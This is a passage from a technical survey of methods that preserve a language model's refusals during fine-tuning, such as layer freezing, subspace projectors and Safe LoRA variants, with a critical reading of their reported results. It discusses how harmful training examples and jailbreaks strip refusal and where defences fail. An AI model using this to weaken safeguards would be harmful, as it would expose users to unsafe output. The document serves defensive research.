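| Phi-3-mini | 11–15 | 99–100% | 1% | 1–5% | 0–3% |

The published band did not clearly outperform the control. It looked most useful in gemma-2b-it, but the control still had a higher refusal rate in one of the three runs.

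If the published bands count layers from 1, the layers frozen in the experiment may be off by one. That probably doesn't explain the result, because freezing all of layers 0–17 also failed in Llama-3.1-8B, a close relative of Llama-3-8B.

These results may differ from the original SPPFT results because of the training data. Lee and colleagues say the original tests used backdoor or ordinary instruction data, although Baek also lists harmful data. Protecting a band of layers could preserve refusal when ordinary training would weaken it as a side effect, but fail when many examples teach the model to comply with harmful requests.

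Freezing improved the safety of the replies more than the refusal counts suggest. When layers 0–20 of OLMo-2-13B were frozen, for example, Llama Guard classified 23–63% of replies as unsafe, compared with 89–95% when no layers were frozen. In Llama-3.1-8B, the unsafe share fell much less, from 94–98% to 89–92%. Freezing the same number of layers at the output end of the network made little difference in most models.

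The two measures give different results because a reply can be harmless without containing a refusal phrase. Such replies rose from 7% to 30% of all replies when the layers up to the transition depth were frozen, and two thirds of them contained a legal or ethical warning. Asked for a program to steal company data, one model repeated the request and called it "highly illegal and unethical". Anyone who tests a partial band should therefore report both measures. Despite the rise in these harmless replies, the unsafe share stayed far above its original level in all six models.

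Freezing even more layers helped only some models. When only the last layer could train, refusal stayed at 90–96% in OLMo-2-13B and 66–73% in OLMo-2-7B, but was at most 13% in the other four models. Protecting a middle band of layers but not the earliest ones isn't safe either, because changes in the first few layers alone were enough to remove most refusals in all six models.

### How much harmful data a partial freeze can withstand

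A company that fine-tunes a model for a customer is more likely to have a large dataset with a few harmful examples than one in which every example is harmful. Lee and colleagues tested this case by training Llama-3.1-8B on 100 examples, of which 5%, 15% or 35% were harmful. They measured task learning by the average negative log-likelihood of held-out reference answers, which is lower when the model gives those answers a higher probability. This average was 1.94 before training.

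| Harmful share | Refusal, nothing frozen | Refusal, layers 0–17 frozen | Refusal, equally many layers frozen elsewhere | Task loss, nothing frozen | Task loss, layers 0–17 frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% | 2–6% | 1.44–1.53 | 1.52–1.56 |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% | 0–2% | 1.46–1.49 | 1.54 |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% | 0–2% | 1.44–1.45 | 1.53–1.55 |

At 5%, freezing layers 0–17 preserved most refusals, and the unsafe share was 8–16%, compared with 78–94% without freezing. The control shows that the position of the frozen layers mattered, not just their number. At 15%, most of the protection was gone, but the unsafe share of 42–66% was still lower than the 82–98% without freezing.

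The frozen model also learned most of the task, keeping between 80% and 88% of the improvement in task loss, based on the middle of each range. However, written answers can get worse without likelihood showing it, as happened when the same researchers repaired models by deleting directions from the update.

With 100 examples, a 5% share means five harmful examples. The experiment can't separate the effects of share and number, but other runs suggest the number matters a lot. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on harmful examples alone, the freeze preserved 91–96% refusal after five examples and still held at ten, but had collapsed by 25. In the mixed data, it had mostly failed by 15 harmful examples. A dataset of 10,000 examples with a 1% harmful share would contain 100 harmful examples, so it would be risky to assume that this share is safe because 5% was safe in the small experiment.

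The limit also varies between models. After 25 harmful examples, OLMo-2-7B kept refusal at 95–98% with its lower layers frozen, compared with 30–50% in the matched control. Tulu-3-8B kept only 21–52% and Qwen2.5-14B 33–60%. In Yi-1.5-9B, ten examples did little harm whether the lower or upper layers were frozen, so that result can't be attributed to which layers were frozen.

These results concern accidental contamination. Someone trying to remove refusal can get around a partial freeze, and none of the layer bands tested prevented this in every model.

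### What carries over from freezing to projection

Freezing a layer is the same as protecting all of its input directions (k = d_in). A projector with a smaller k lets the layer learn in the remaining directions, but its protection depends on how well the recorded prompts represent other harmful requests.

Projectors therefore permit every update that freezing the same layers permits. If freezing layers 0–17 doesn't preserve refusal, projecting the updates in those layers and leaving layers 18–31 unconstrained is unlikely to do better. Training could happen to find a safer solution because more updates are possible, but the projectors don't guarantee it.

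The failure of partial freezing is much weaker evidence about projectors that cover every trained layer. GuardSpace has a projector for each layer it trains, and Zhang and colleagues found that its harmful score stayed near 5% even with 100 harmful examples in the training data, the number at which partial freezing failed. The comparison isn't controlled, since the model, the safety measure and the amount of harmless data all differed. A direct test would put the same projectors in layers 0–17 and then in all 32 layers, and train on the same data both times.

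Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that protecting directions can work where freezing weights does not. Their method, WSR-Tune, records the inputs to a weight matrix W on harmful prompts and refusals, and finds the eigenvectors of XXᵀ as before. With all the eigenvectors as the columns of U, it rewrites the weights as

W̃ = WU.

Each entry of W̃ sets how strongly one output responds to one input direction. WSR-Tune ranks these entries by the size of their gradients on safety examples, freezes the highest-ranked share, and trains the rest. Freezing a whole column of W̃ would be the same as projecting out that column's input direction. WSR-Tune can also freeze part of a column, which protects the direction for only some outputs.

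In safety-tuned Llama-2-7B, they compared this with freezing safety-relevant weights in the usual coordinates. The harmfulness measure averages results on plain harmful requests and three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around refusal:

| What stays frozen during fine-tuning | Harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53.84 |
| 10% of the original weights | 33.95 |
| 30% of the original weights | 21.44 |
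| 50% of the original weights | 18.43 |
| 10% of the coefficients in W̃ | 14.67 |

Freezing a tenth of the coefficients worked better than freezing half of the original weights. The response to one input direction depends on many weights, so freezing some of them still lets the others change it. This experiment froze selected weights within layers rather than whole layers, so it doesn't contradict the results above. But it shows that a poor result from freezing can be due to what was frozen, not only how much.

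### When a partial band is a reasonable choice

Protecting only a band of layers is defensible when the user controls the training data, has screened it, and expects at most a handful of harmful examples to remain. The evidence is strongest for freezing the lower half of Llama-3.1-8B, which kept refusing harmful requests after training on ten harmful examples but not after 25. The original tests of the narrower SPPFT bands support them, but with 100 harmful examples they did no better than the matched control, and Lee and colleagues did not test them with fewer. For another model, the user would have to find the limit by adding known numbers of harmful examples to test runs.

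Protecting every trained layer is safer when customers supply the data, when the dataset is too large to screen well, or when nobody has measured the model's limit. With LoRA, only the weight matrices that have adapters need a projector. The others stay frozen, and a frozen matrix gives the same output whenever its input is the same. The layer-by-layer argument therefore works as long as every matrix is either frozen or projected.

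A user who wants fewer projectors can train fewer layers and protect all of them. For example, a 32-layer model with adapters only in layers 16–31 would need 112 projectors instead of 224, with one for each of the seven modules in every trained layer. The guarantee for the recorded prompts would be the same as with full coverage, but the lower half of the network could not adapt to the new task.

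## Choosing modules and giving each its own rank

The 112 projectors in the last example need only 64 different subspaces, because some matrices in a layer receive the same input. The query, key and value matrices all receive one normalised copy of the hidden state, and the MLP gate and up matrices both receive a second. The attention output matrix receives the attention heads' output, and the down matrix receives the product of the gate and up outputs. An input-side projector depends only on the recorded inputs, so four subspaces per layer cover all seven matrices.

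Matrices that share an input can still have different values of k, since each can use a different number of leading columns from the same U.

### How much memory the projectors take

A full projector for a d-dimensional input is a d by d matrix, which takes 2d² bytes in a 16-bit format. In each layer of Llama-2-7B, the seven modules read four distinct inputs. Three have 4,096 dimensions, and the down projection's input has 11,008, so the projectors for one layer take 3 × 33.6 + 242.4 = 343 MB. The projectors for all 32 layers take 11 GB, compared with about 13.5 GB for the model's own weights. If each module had its own projector instead of sharing one with modules that read the same input, the total would be 14.2 GB.

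It isn't necessary to store P at all. Since P = I − UUᵀ, the projected adapter matrix is

AP = A − (AU)Uᵀ,

which needs only the k columns of U, or 2dk bytes. If k is more than half of d, it is cheaper to store the d − k free directions instead. After training, the user can add BAP to W and discard the projector, so it costs nothing when the model runs.

| Matrices with adapters | Adapters | Input subspaces | Full projectors | 32 basis vectors each |
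|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and value | 64 | 32 | 1.1 GB | 8 MB |
| All four in attention | 128 | 64 | 2.1 GB | 17 MB |
| All seven | 224 | 128 | 11.0 GB | 48 MB |

With k = 1,024 in every module, the basis vectors for all seven matrices would take 1.5 GB. Computing them is harder than storing them. The time for an eigendecomposition grows roughly with the cube of the number of inputs, so the down projection's takes about 19 times as long as that of a module with 4,096 inputs.

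### The same rule in modules of different width

Protecting 32 directions covers 0.8% of a query matrix's input dimensions but 0.3% of the down projection's. Protecting the same share of both, for example an eighth, would require 512 directions in the query matrix and 1,376 in the down projection.

An energy cutoff adjusts k to the spectrum, but a high cutoff can protect most of a module's directions. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue is proportional to 1/i in both modules. A fixed k of 32 covers 46% of the energy at width 4,096 and 41% at width 11,008. A 95% cutoff protects about 2,600 directions in the narrower module and 6,700 in the wider one, which leaves about 1,500 and 4,300 free. Real spectra could be much steeper or flatter, so it is worth printing k for every module before training.

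### Ranks from the entropy of the spectrum

In *LSSF*, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2025) repair a model after fine-tuning, using a separate rank for each matrix. They train a copy of the aligned model on 500 harmful examples and subtract the copy's weights from the aligned model's to get a "safety vector" for each matrix. They then add part of each vector to the fine-tuned model.

To choose the part, they record each matrix's outputs on 128 harmful questions with refusals, standardise each token's output, and compute the singular value decomposition. If pᵢ is the share of the energy in direction i, the entropy of the first k directions is

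H(k) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + pₖ log pₖ).

LSSF keeps the fewest directions for which H(k) exceeds a share η of the total entropy. For the six-direction spectrum used earlier (60, 25, 8, 4, 2 and 1), the two kinds of share are:

| Directions kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of energy | 60% | 85% | 93% | 97% | 99% | 100% |
| Share of entropy | 28% | 59% | 77% | 89% | 96% | 100% |

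The entropy rule gives small directions more weight than the energy rule does. A threshold of 0.9 keeps five directions under the entropy rule but three under the energy rule, so a threshold chosen for one rule can't be reused for the other. The extra weight also makes the entropy rule less sensitive to a large common average. In the earlier example, such an average cut k from four to one under a 95% energy cutoff, but it would cut k only from five to four under the entropy rule with η = 0.9.

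Zhou and colleagues say that a matrix encodes safety densely if a few directions are enough to reach the threshold. In Llama-3.1-8B, the query matrix was densest in the early layers and the attention output matrix in the later ones. At layer 15, with η = 0.9, the proportions of directions kept for the query and value matrices differed by more than 30%.

Width could explain much of that difference. The value matrix in this model has 1,024 outputs and the query matrix has 4,096. If safety were equally concentrated in both and each needed 410 directions, that would be 40% of the value matrix's directions and 10% of the query matrix's.

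Zhou and colleagues also varied η. The refusal rate rose with η and came close to 100% above 0.8, while answer quality on the new task fell only slightly. A smaller rank could also work if they added the safety vector more strongly. With η at 0.5, a weight above 2.5 on the leading direction restored almost all refusals.

The LSSF paper doesn't compare these ranks with a uniform rank. It does compare LSSF with RESTA, which adds the safety vector without restricting it to a subspace and lowers task accuracy more. This result supports using only part of the vector, but a uniform rank with the same total number of directions might have worked just as well.

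### Ranks from safety scores

In *Improve Safety Training of Large Language Models with Safety-Critical Singular Vectors Localization*, Gu, Wang and Mao (2025) make a direct comparison with uniform ranks for the related problem of training a model to resist jailbreaks while trying to keep it useful. They confine the safety training to directions that matter for safety, whereas a safety subspace constraint keeps task training out of such directions. The rank they choose is therefore the adapter rank, r, not k.

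They score each output-side singular vector uᵢ of a weight matrix as follows:

1. Record the matrix's outputs on safety examples and put their 128 leading directions in a matrix U_s. Do the same with ordinary instructions to get U_o.
2. Compute the part of uᵢ that lies in each subspace, ‖U_sᵀuᵢ‖² and ‖U_oᵀuᵢ‖².
3. Subtract the second number from the first.

A vector that matters for both safety and ordinary tasks gets a score near zero. To set the rank, the method adds up the positive scores in the matrix, multiplies the sum by α = 0.1, and takes the highest-scoring vectors until their total score exceeds that product. It caps the rank at 128 and rounds it up to a power of two.

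Suppose that five vectors score 0.6 and the rest score zero. The target is 0.3, so one vector is enough. If 1,000 vectors score 0.02 each, the target is 2, which takes 101 vectors, and the rule rounds that number up to 128. The rule gives a higher rank to matrices whose scores are more spread out. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, these were mostly MLP matrices and matrices in early layers.

Gu and colleagues take a high rank as a sign that a matrix encodes safety densely, while Zhou and colleagues use "dense" for a matrix that needs a low rank, so their statements about density can't be compared directly.

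Giving each matrix its own rank, instead of using a uniform rank of 128, reduced the adapter from 640 MB to 190 MB with two safety training methods, ReFAT and CAT. ReFAT removes the model's internal refusal signal during training so that the model learns to refuse without it. With this method, the average attack success rate rose from 9.7% to 10.1%. With CAT, which trains on perturbed inputs, it rose from 10.2% to 15.2%.

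A fairer test compares adapters of similar size. Gu and colleagues also trained with smaller uniform ranks and other values of α, all with ReFAT. The sizes for uniform ranks below 128 assume that size is proportional to rank:

| α | Size | Attack success | Closest uniform rank | Size | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 70 MB | 16.2% | 16 | 80 MB | 16.0% |
| 0.1 | 190 MB | 10.1% | 32 | 160 MB | 13.7% |
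| 0.2 | 386 MB | 11.2% | 64 | 320 MB | 11.3% |
| 0.3 | 542 MB | 10.7% | 128 | 640 MB | 9.7% |

Separate ranks have a clear advantage only at α = 0.1, and much of it comes from one attack, GCG. GCG succeeded 2.5% of the time there, but 12% at both higher values of α and 22.5% at the lower one. If it had succeeded 12% of the time at α = 0.1, the average success rate would be 11.5%, about the same as with a uniform rank of 64. Separate ranks would still usefully reduce size, but these results don't show that they are generally better.

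One could instead use the scores to protect the highest-scoring vectors from task training. This would probably reduce accuracy only slightly, but it would leave unprotected the directions that safety shares with ordinary tasks, and harmless training may damage refusal through those directions. Gu and colleagues did not test this.

### When Safe LoRA corrects an adapter

Instead of setting a rank for each matrix, Safe LoRA decides which adapters to correct. With V as the weight difference between the aligned and base models and D as the trained update, Hsu and colleagues define a projection and a similarity:

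M = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

s = ⟨D, MD⟩ / (‖D‖ ‖MD‖)

Here ⟨D, MD⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries of D and MD. If s is below a threshold τ, the method replaces D with MD; otherwise it leaves the adapter unchanged. For an exact projection, s² is the share of the update's energy inside the subspace, so τ = 0.35 replaces adapters with less than about 12% of their energy inside, and τ = 0.5 replaces those with less than 25%.

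This definition doesn't work if V is square and invertible, because M is then the identity matrix, s is always 1, and no adapter needs correction. The query and value matrices in Llama-2-7B are square, so the exact version only works if V lacks full rank, or seems to because of rounding.

Hsu and colleagues' main results use an approximation, M = VVᵀ/‖V‖, that is about 250 times as fast as the exact projection. It multiplies the part of the update along each output direction of V by the squared singular value divided by ‖V‖, so it is not a true projection. It can amplify an update or almost delete it, depending on the size of V. For example, if the squared singular values are 60, 25, 8, 4, 2 and 1, ‖V‖ is 10 and the factors range from 6 down to 0.1. If V were a hundredth of that size, they would range from 0.06 down to 0.001.

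The similarity depends on V's spectrum but not on V's size. If V's energy is spread evenly over m of d output directions, an update with no preferred direction has s = √(m/d). With 4,096 outputs, s is below 0.35 if m is less than about 500 and below 0.5 if m is less than 1,024. The same threshold can therefore select many adapters in one model and few in another, even if the updates are equally harmful.

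### How sensitive the threshold is

Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on dialogue summaries mixed with 100 harmful examples. Setting τ = 0.35 selected 7 of the 64 adapters (11%) for correction. Correcting them lowered the harmfulness score from 2.63 to 1.30 on a scale of 1 to 5, and lowered ROUGE-1, a measure of summary quality, from 50.7% to 49.8%. Correcting more adapters generally reduced quality further. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, they corrected about 35% of the adapters, a larger share that they attribute to the model's weaker alignment.

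The right number of adapters to correct also depends on how much of the data is harmful. Hsu and colleagues corrected 7, 18 and 34 adapters when 10%, 30% and 50% of the data was harmful, and every adapter when all of it was. Someone who doesn't know how much of a customer's data is harmful can't copy these settings.

*CSULoRA* tested the method on two other models, with 5% harmful examples in the training data. A threshold of 0.35 selected very few adapters and made almost no difference. The default in the released code, 0.5, gave these attack success rates:

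| Model | Before training | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA, τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 2.7% | 60.6% | 62.1% |
| Gemma-3-4B-it | 2.5% | 48.9% | 4.0% |

*CSULoRA* doesn't report how many adapters the 0.5 threshold selected, so either the threshold or the projection itself could have caused the failure on Llama.

Some results from Zhang and colleagues also look like threshold problems. After they trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless maths problems, Safe LoRA and ordinary LoRA had identical harmful scores and accuracy, as would happen if no adapter fell below the threshold. With harmful examples in the data, Qwen-2-7B had an accuracy of 66.4% after ordinary LoRA but 50.4% after Safe LoRA, close to the 49.0% it had before training, so the correction seems to have removed most of what the model had learned.

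Li and colleagues call Safe LoRA unstable because it depends on such settings. A user can at least count the selected adapters before running any safety tests. If the threshold selects no adapters, or nearly all of them, it probably needs changing.

### Removing a fixed number of adapters

Ao, Dong and colleagues, in *Safe Pruning LoRA*, avoid a fixed threshold by ranking the adapters and deleting the ten that rank highest. Their method, SPLoRA, measures the distance between each update and its projection, dᵢ = ‖Dᵢ − MᵢDᵢ‖, and converts it to a score:

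uᵢ = (d_max − d_min)(dᵢ − d_mean) / IQR,

where IQR is the range of the middle half of the distances. As written, everything except dᵢ is the same for all adapters, so the conversion doesn't change their order. Deleting the ten highest scores is the same as deleting the ten largest distances.

Unlike Safe LoRA's similarity, this distance grows with the size of the update. For an exact projection, dᵢ = ‖Dᵢ‖√(1 − s²). An update of size 10 with a similarity of 0.6 has a distance of 8, and one of size 1 with a similarity of 0.2 has a distance of about 1. SPLoRA would delete the large update first, but Safe LoRA with τ = 0.35 would correct only the small one. SPLoRA's choice seems more sensible, since a tiny update is unlikely to do much damage. In Llama-2-7B-Chat, SPLoRA selected adapters throughout the network, while Safe LoRA selected them mainly in the first and last layers.

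Ao and colleagues also projected the adapters that SPLoRA selects instead of deleting them. Their results separate the effect of the selection from the effect of the correction. The attack success rates after training on dialogue summaries with 100 harmful examples were:

| Model | Ordinary LoRA | Safe LoRA | SPLoRA's selection, projected | SPLoRA's selection, deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 25.3% | 8.6% | 6.7% | 6.9% |
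| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 22.5% | 9.4% | 6.2% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 23.5% | 9.4% | 9.1% | 8.9% |
| Gemma-7B-it | 70.5% | 33.6% | 29.7% | 25.6% |

Selecting by distance was slightly better than selecting by similarity in every model. Deleting the selected adapters worked about as well as projecting them, so the part that projection keeps seems to add little.

Ao and colleagues also tried deleting 5, 15 and 20 adapters from Llama-2-7B-Chat. Attack success was 7.9% with 5 deletions, 6.9% with 10, 7.6% with 15 and 8.6% with 20. The increase after 10 is odd, because deleting every adapter would restore the original model, which had a rate of 5.2%. The remaining adapters may behave differently without the ones they were trained with, or the differences may be noise.

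Deleting a fixed number of adapters doesn't transfer between settings any better than using a threshold. In *CSULoRA*'s tests, deleting ten adapters left attack success at 52.3% on the Llama model and 50.2% on Gemma, close to the rates with ordinary LoRA. Those tests used 1,000 harmful examples instead of 100, which may have spread the damage over more adapters.

### Projecting inputs, outputs or both

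GuardSpace projects the input side of an update, while SaLoRA, Safe LoRA and LSSF work on the output side. *CSULoRA* uses both sides. It cites OPLoRA, which also uses both and keeps updates away from the main singular directions of the frozen weights to prevent forgetting in general.

The table compares the options on a layer with two inputs and two outputs. Harmful prompts in the recording use only the first input, and refusal depends on the first output. Training produces the update D = [4, 3; 2, 1]. The last column gives the average energy that a random update would keep in a large layer with a quarter of its input dimensions and a quarter of its output dimensions protected.

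| What the projection removes | Update left | Output change, recorded prompt (1, 0) | Output change, unrecorded prompt (1, 1) | Energy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | [4, 3; 2, 1] | (4, 2) | (7, 3) | 100% |
| Everything from protected inputs | [0, 3; 0, 1] | (0, 0) | (3, 1) | 75% |
| Everything to protected outputs | [0, 0; 2, 1] | (0, 2) | (0, 3) | 75% |
| Both of these | [0, 0; 0, 1] | (0, 0) | (0, 1) | 56% |
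| Only what goes from protected inputs to protected outputs | [0, 3; 2, 1] | (0, 2) | (3, 3) | 94% |

Projecting both sides protects recorded prompts no better than projecting the inputs alone, but on unrecorded prompts it also keeps leakage from reaching the protected outputs. The last option restricts learning least. It protects recorded prompts as well as an output-side projector does, but it lets other inputs change the protected outputs.

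Output-side projectors also need more memory, because matrices that share an input still produce different outputs. Llama-2-7B would need seven output subspaces per layer, and storing them as full projectors would take about 21 GB in total. Storing 32 basis vectors per matrix instead would take only 87 MB, so the extra memory would matter little.

The published comparisons can't show which side works best. *CSULoRA* did better than Safe LoRA on both of its test models, but it also shrinks parts of the update gradually and has no threshold, so the second projector may not be the reason for the better results. A proper test would change only the side and keep the recorded prompts and k the same.

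## Task accuracy lost for safety kept

Comparing methods also requires agreement on how to measure losses in accuracy and safety. The accuracy lost to a constraint is how much lower accuracy is after fine-tuning with the constraint than after fine-tuning on the same data without it. Safety needs a different baseline, the model before fine-tuning, because the aim is to keep the refusals it already had.

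Almost any method looks good if its accuracy is compared with the model before fine-tuning and its harmful score with the model after ordinary fine-tuning. Suppose accuracy is 20% before fine-tuning, 40% after ordinary fine-tuning and 25% after constrained fine-tuning, and the harmful scores are 2%, 50% and 15%. Someone could report that the constrained model gained five points of accuracy and that the constraint cut the harmful score by 35 points. But the constraint also removed three quarters of the accuracy gain from ordinary fine-tuning, and the harmful score is still over seven times what it was before fine-tuning.

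If fine-tuning without a constraint doesn't improve accuracy on a task, that task can't show how much accuracy a constraint loses. *CSULoRA* describes this problem with general instruction following and dialogue summarization, two common choices in this field. The original and fine-tuned models scored about the same on both.

### GuardSpace's results

Zhang and colleagues trained each model on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful by default. They took this setup from Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AsFT*, and AsFT is also the strongest earlier method in their comparison. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

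task loss + λ‖(I − M)D‖².

D is the update and M is the exact projection from Safe LoRA, so the penalty discourages changes outside the weight-difference subspace without forbidding them. Yang and colleagues set λ to 1.

The tasks were SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative, AGNEWS, which asks for the topic of a news item, and GSM8K. Each cell gives the harmful score and then the task accuracy, in percent:

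| Model and task | Before training | LoRA | AsFT | GuardSpace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, SST-2 | 2.4 / 28.9 | 48.0 / 94.5 | 6.0 / 93.3 | 1.2 / 95.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, AGNEWS | 2.4 / 64.7 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 2.4 / 85.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, GSM8K | 2.4 / 13.8 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 3.6 / 28.0 |
| Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, GSM8K | 4.8 / 49.0 | 30.0 / 66.4 | 7.2 / 63.4 | 3.2 / 65.4 |
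| Gemma-2-9B-IT, GSM8K | 2.0 / 77.2 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 4.8 / 74.2 | 2.8 / 70.2 |

GuardSpace kept the harmful score close to its original level in every row. Its accuracy was higher than LoRA's in four rows and one point lower in the other, so it doesn't appear to reduce accuracy overall.

The comparison with LoRA isn't quite fair, however, because GuardSpace's adapters had rank 128, while the LoRA baseline had rank 8 and covered only the query and value modules. The larger adapters might explain the higher accuracy. The Llama-2 results for LoRA and AsFT also match those of Yang and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they probably come from the same runs rather than new ones alongside GuardSpace.

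GuardSpace without its projector is a better baseline because both versions start from the same adapter. In the earlier comparison on GSM8K with Llama-2, adding the projector removed nearly all the harm and lowered accuracy by 0.6 points. The special initialization had much less effect.

The projector also kept attack success on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful prompts, close to its minimum through eight passes over the training data. Without the projector, attack success rose above 20% after six or seven passes.

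### How much of the difference is noise

Zhang and colleagues don't give the sizes of their test sets, but they seem to have used 250 prompts for the harmful score and 500 problems for GSM8K. Almost all the harmful scores are multiples of 0.4%, which is one prompt in 250, and almost all the GSM8K accuracies are multiples of 0.2%, which is one problem in 500. A few don't fit, such as a harmful score of 15.8% and an accuracy of 19.3%.

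If two models have true rates p₁ and p₂ and each answers n items, the standard error of the difference is

√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

A difference of less than about two standard errors could easily be chance. For Llama-2 on GSM8K, the main comparisons are:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, GuardSpace and AsFT | 2.0 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Accuracy, GuardSpace and LoRA | 4.2 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
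| Accuracy, without and with the projector | 0.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Harm, GuardSpace and AsFT | 10.8 | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| Harm, without and with the projector | 48.4 | 3.4 | 14.4 |
| Harm, zero and special initialization | 1.6 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Harm, GuardSpace and the original model | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

The safety advantage over AsFT is far too large to be chance, but the accuracy advantage could be chance. The benefit of the special initialization is also uncertain, since it only reduced unsafe replies from 13 to 9. The projector lowered measured accuracy by only 0.6 points, but the data are also consistent with a true loss of up to about six points.

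The formula assumes that the two models answered separate sets of problems. If they answered the same 500, only the problems that one model solved and the other missed affect the comparison. GuardSpace solved 140 and AsFT 130. This 10-problem lead would be convincing if the models disagreed on at most 26 problems, for example 18 that only GuardSpace solved and 8 that only AsFT solved. Two separately trained models that each solve about a quarter of the problems would probably disagree on many more.

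Harmful scores also vary between training runs. When Zhang and colleagues raised the harmful share of the data from 10% to 15%, LoRA's harmful score fell from 56% to 34%, then rose to 60% at a share of 20%. More harmful data should not make a model safer, and the fall is five standard errors, too large for the choice of test prompts to explain, so much of it must come from the particular training run.

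This makes a single run weak evidence, but GuardSpace's safety result rests on five runs, at shares from 0% to 20%. Its harmful score stayed between 1.2% and 3.6%, while AsFT's rose from 2.4% to 20.8%. Over the five runs, GuardSpace's accuracy averaged 25.9% and LoRA's averaged 24.5%, again too close to separate.

Detecting a small loss of accuracy takes much more testing. Each model would have to answer about 4,000 problems for a two-point difference in accuracy to equal two standard errors, but the full GSM8K test set has only 1,319. Using the full set and repeating the training several times would be better.

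### When fine-tuning lowers accuracy

Gemma-2-9B-IT solved 77.2% of the problems before ordinary fine-tuning and 69.8% after. The drop is 2.7 standard errors, so it is probably real. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model's original training had already prepared it well for reasoning, and that fine-tuning on a small new dataset disturbed this.

GuardSpace reached 70.2% accuracy, slightly better than LoRA but seven points worse than the model before fine-tuning. Safe LoRA reached 77.0%, probably because it undid most of the training. For this model, a constraint that blocked all learning would have had the best accuracy and kept the original refusals, so the sensible choice would be not to fine-tune on this data.

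Such a case can also distort an average. Across the three models in the table, GuardSpace and AsFT both average 54.5% accuracy on GSM8K. GuardSpace was two points ahead on both Llama-2 and Qwen, where fine-tuning raised accuracy, but four points behind on Gemma, where fine-tuning lowered it. It therefore helps to compare the untuned, unconstrained and constrained scores for each model before averaging.

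### CSULoRA's comparison of seven methods

*CSULoRA* used a larger dataset of 20,000 examples. Of these, 19,000 teach the model to follow precise instructions, such as those about format or length, and 1,000 are harmful. The adapters had rank 16 and covered all four attention modules. The task score below is the average of four accuracy measures on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows such instructions. The attack success rate comes from AdvBench.

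| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, task score | Llama-3.2-3B, attack success | Gemma-3-4B, task score | Gemma-3-4B, attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| SPLoRA | 81.2% | 52.3% | 86.8% | 50.2% |
| SaLoRA | 81.6% | 40.6% | 85.0% | 54.6% |
| AlignGuard-LoRA | 81.8% | 71.5% | 84.4% | 49.2% |
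| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

AlignGuard-LoRA, which penalises drift from safe behaviour during training, failed to protect either model. SaLoRA lowered attack success by 20 points on Llama, much more than chance would explain. On Gemma, attack success was six points higher with SaLoRA than with LoRA, a difference that could be chance. SaLoRA barely reduced task accuracy but provided little protection, at least with 32 protected directions and 64 recorded samples.

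RESTA, the safety-vector method, restored most refusals but lowered task scores by 16 points on Llama and 21 on Gemma. Both models ended with lower task scores and slightly higher attack success than before training. The comparison used only one strength of the safety vector, so a weaker one might have done less damage.

CSULoRA was the only method that worked well on both models. It lost no measurable task accuracy on Gemma, but on Llama it lost 3.8 points, which is 40% of the 9.4 points that LoRA had gained. On the strictest of the four measures, which appears to use 541 prompts, the loss was 5.2 points, or about two standard errors. The claim that CSULoRA made Llama safer than it was originally has less support, because it is based on the difference between 9 successful attacks and 14.

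*CSULoRA* also reports a combined score, which is the task score multiplied by the share of attacks that failed. The untuned Llama scores 71.6, higher than every method except CSULoRA (77.8), so a model can score high without learning the task.

The safety measure has limits too. A program searched the replies for refusal phrases, including statements that a request is illegal or dangerous. It could count a reply that gave such a warning and then the instructions as a refusal, and count nonsense as a successful attack. *CSULoRA* acknowledges that this method can't judge whether a reply is harmful.

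### Why the cost depends on the task

A projector doesn't reduce task accuracy if the task has a good solution outside the protected directions. If we protect four directions in the six-input layer from earlier, each row of the update has two free dimensions. That is enough to produce any output changes for two task inputs, as long as the unprotected parts of those inputs are linearly independent. With four independent inputs, the layer usually can't produce all the desired changes. As k increases, task accuracy can therefore stay the same over a range and then fall once too few free dimensions remain.

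A simple task may need very few update directions. Before fine-tuning, Llama-2 scored 28.9% on SST-2, below the 50% expected from guessing between two labels. It probably failed to answer in the form the test required, so much of its gain may have come from learning to reply with a single label. Many different updates could teach that, and a projector is unlikely to block them all.

The constraint should reduce task accuracy more when task prompts resemble harmful ones. A model that learns to label toxic comments, or to answer questions about dangerous drug combinations, receives inputs that lie largely along protected directions. This can require a much longer update, as in the earlier example. None of the experiments in this section used such a task, so their small accuracy losses may not apply to a company that works with this kind of material.

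### Removing only what conflicts with safety

A projector blocks every change along a protected direction, including changes that would strengthen refusal. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this loss with safety-preserving fine-tuning (SPF). At each step, SPF removes only the components of the task gradient that conflict with a low-rank subspace of safety gradients.

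Suppose a step in the direction (1, 0) strengthens refusal. If the task's step is (−3, 4), its first component weakens refusal, so SPF changes the step to (0, 4). If the task's step is (3, 4), SPF leaves it unchanged, whereas a projector would still reduce it to (0, 4).

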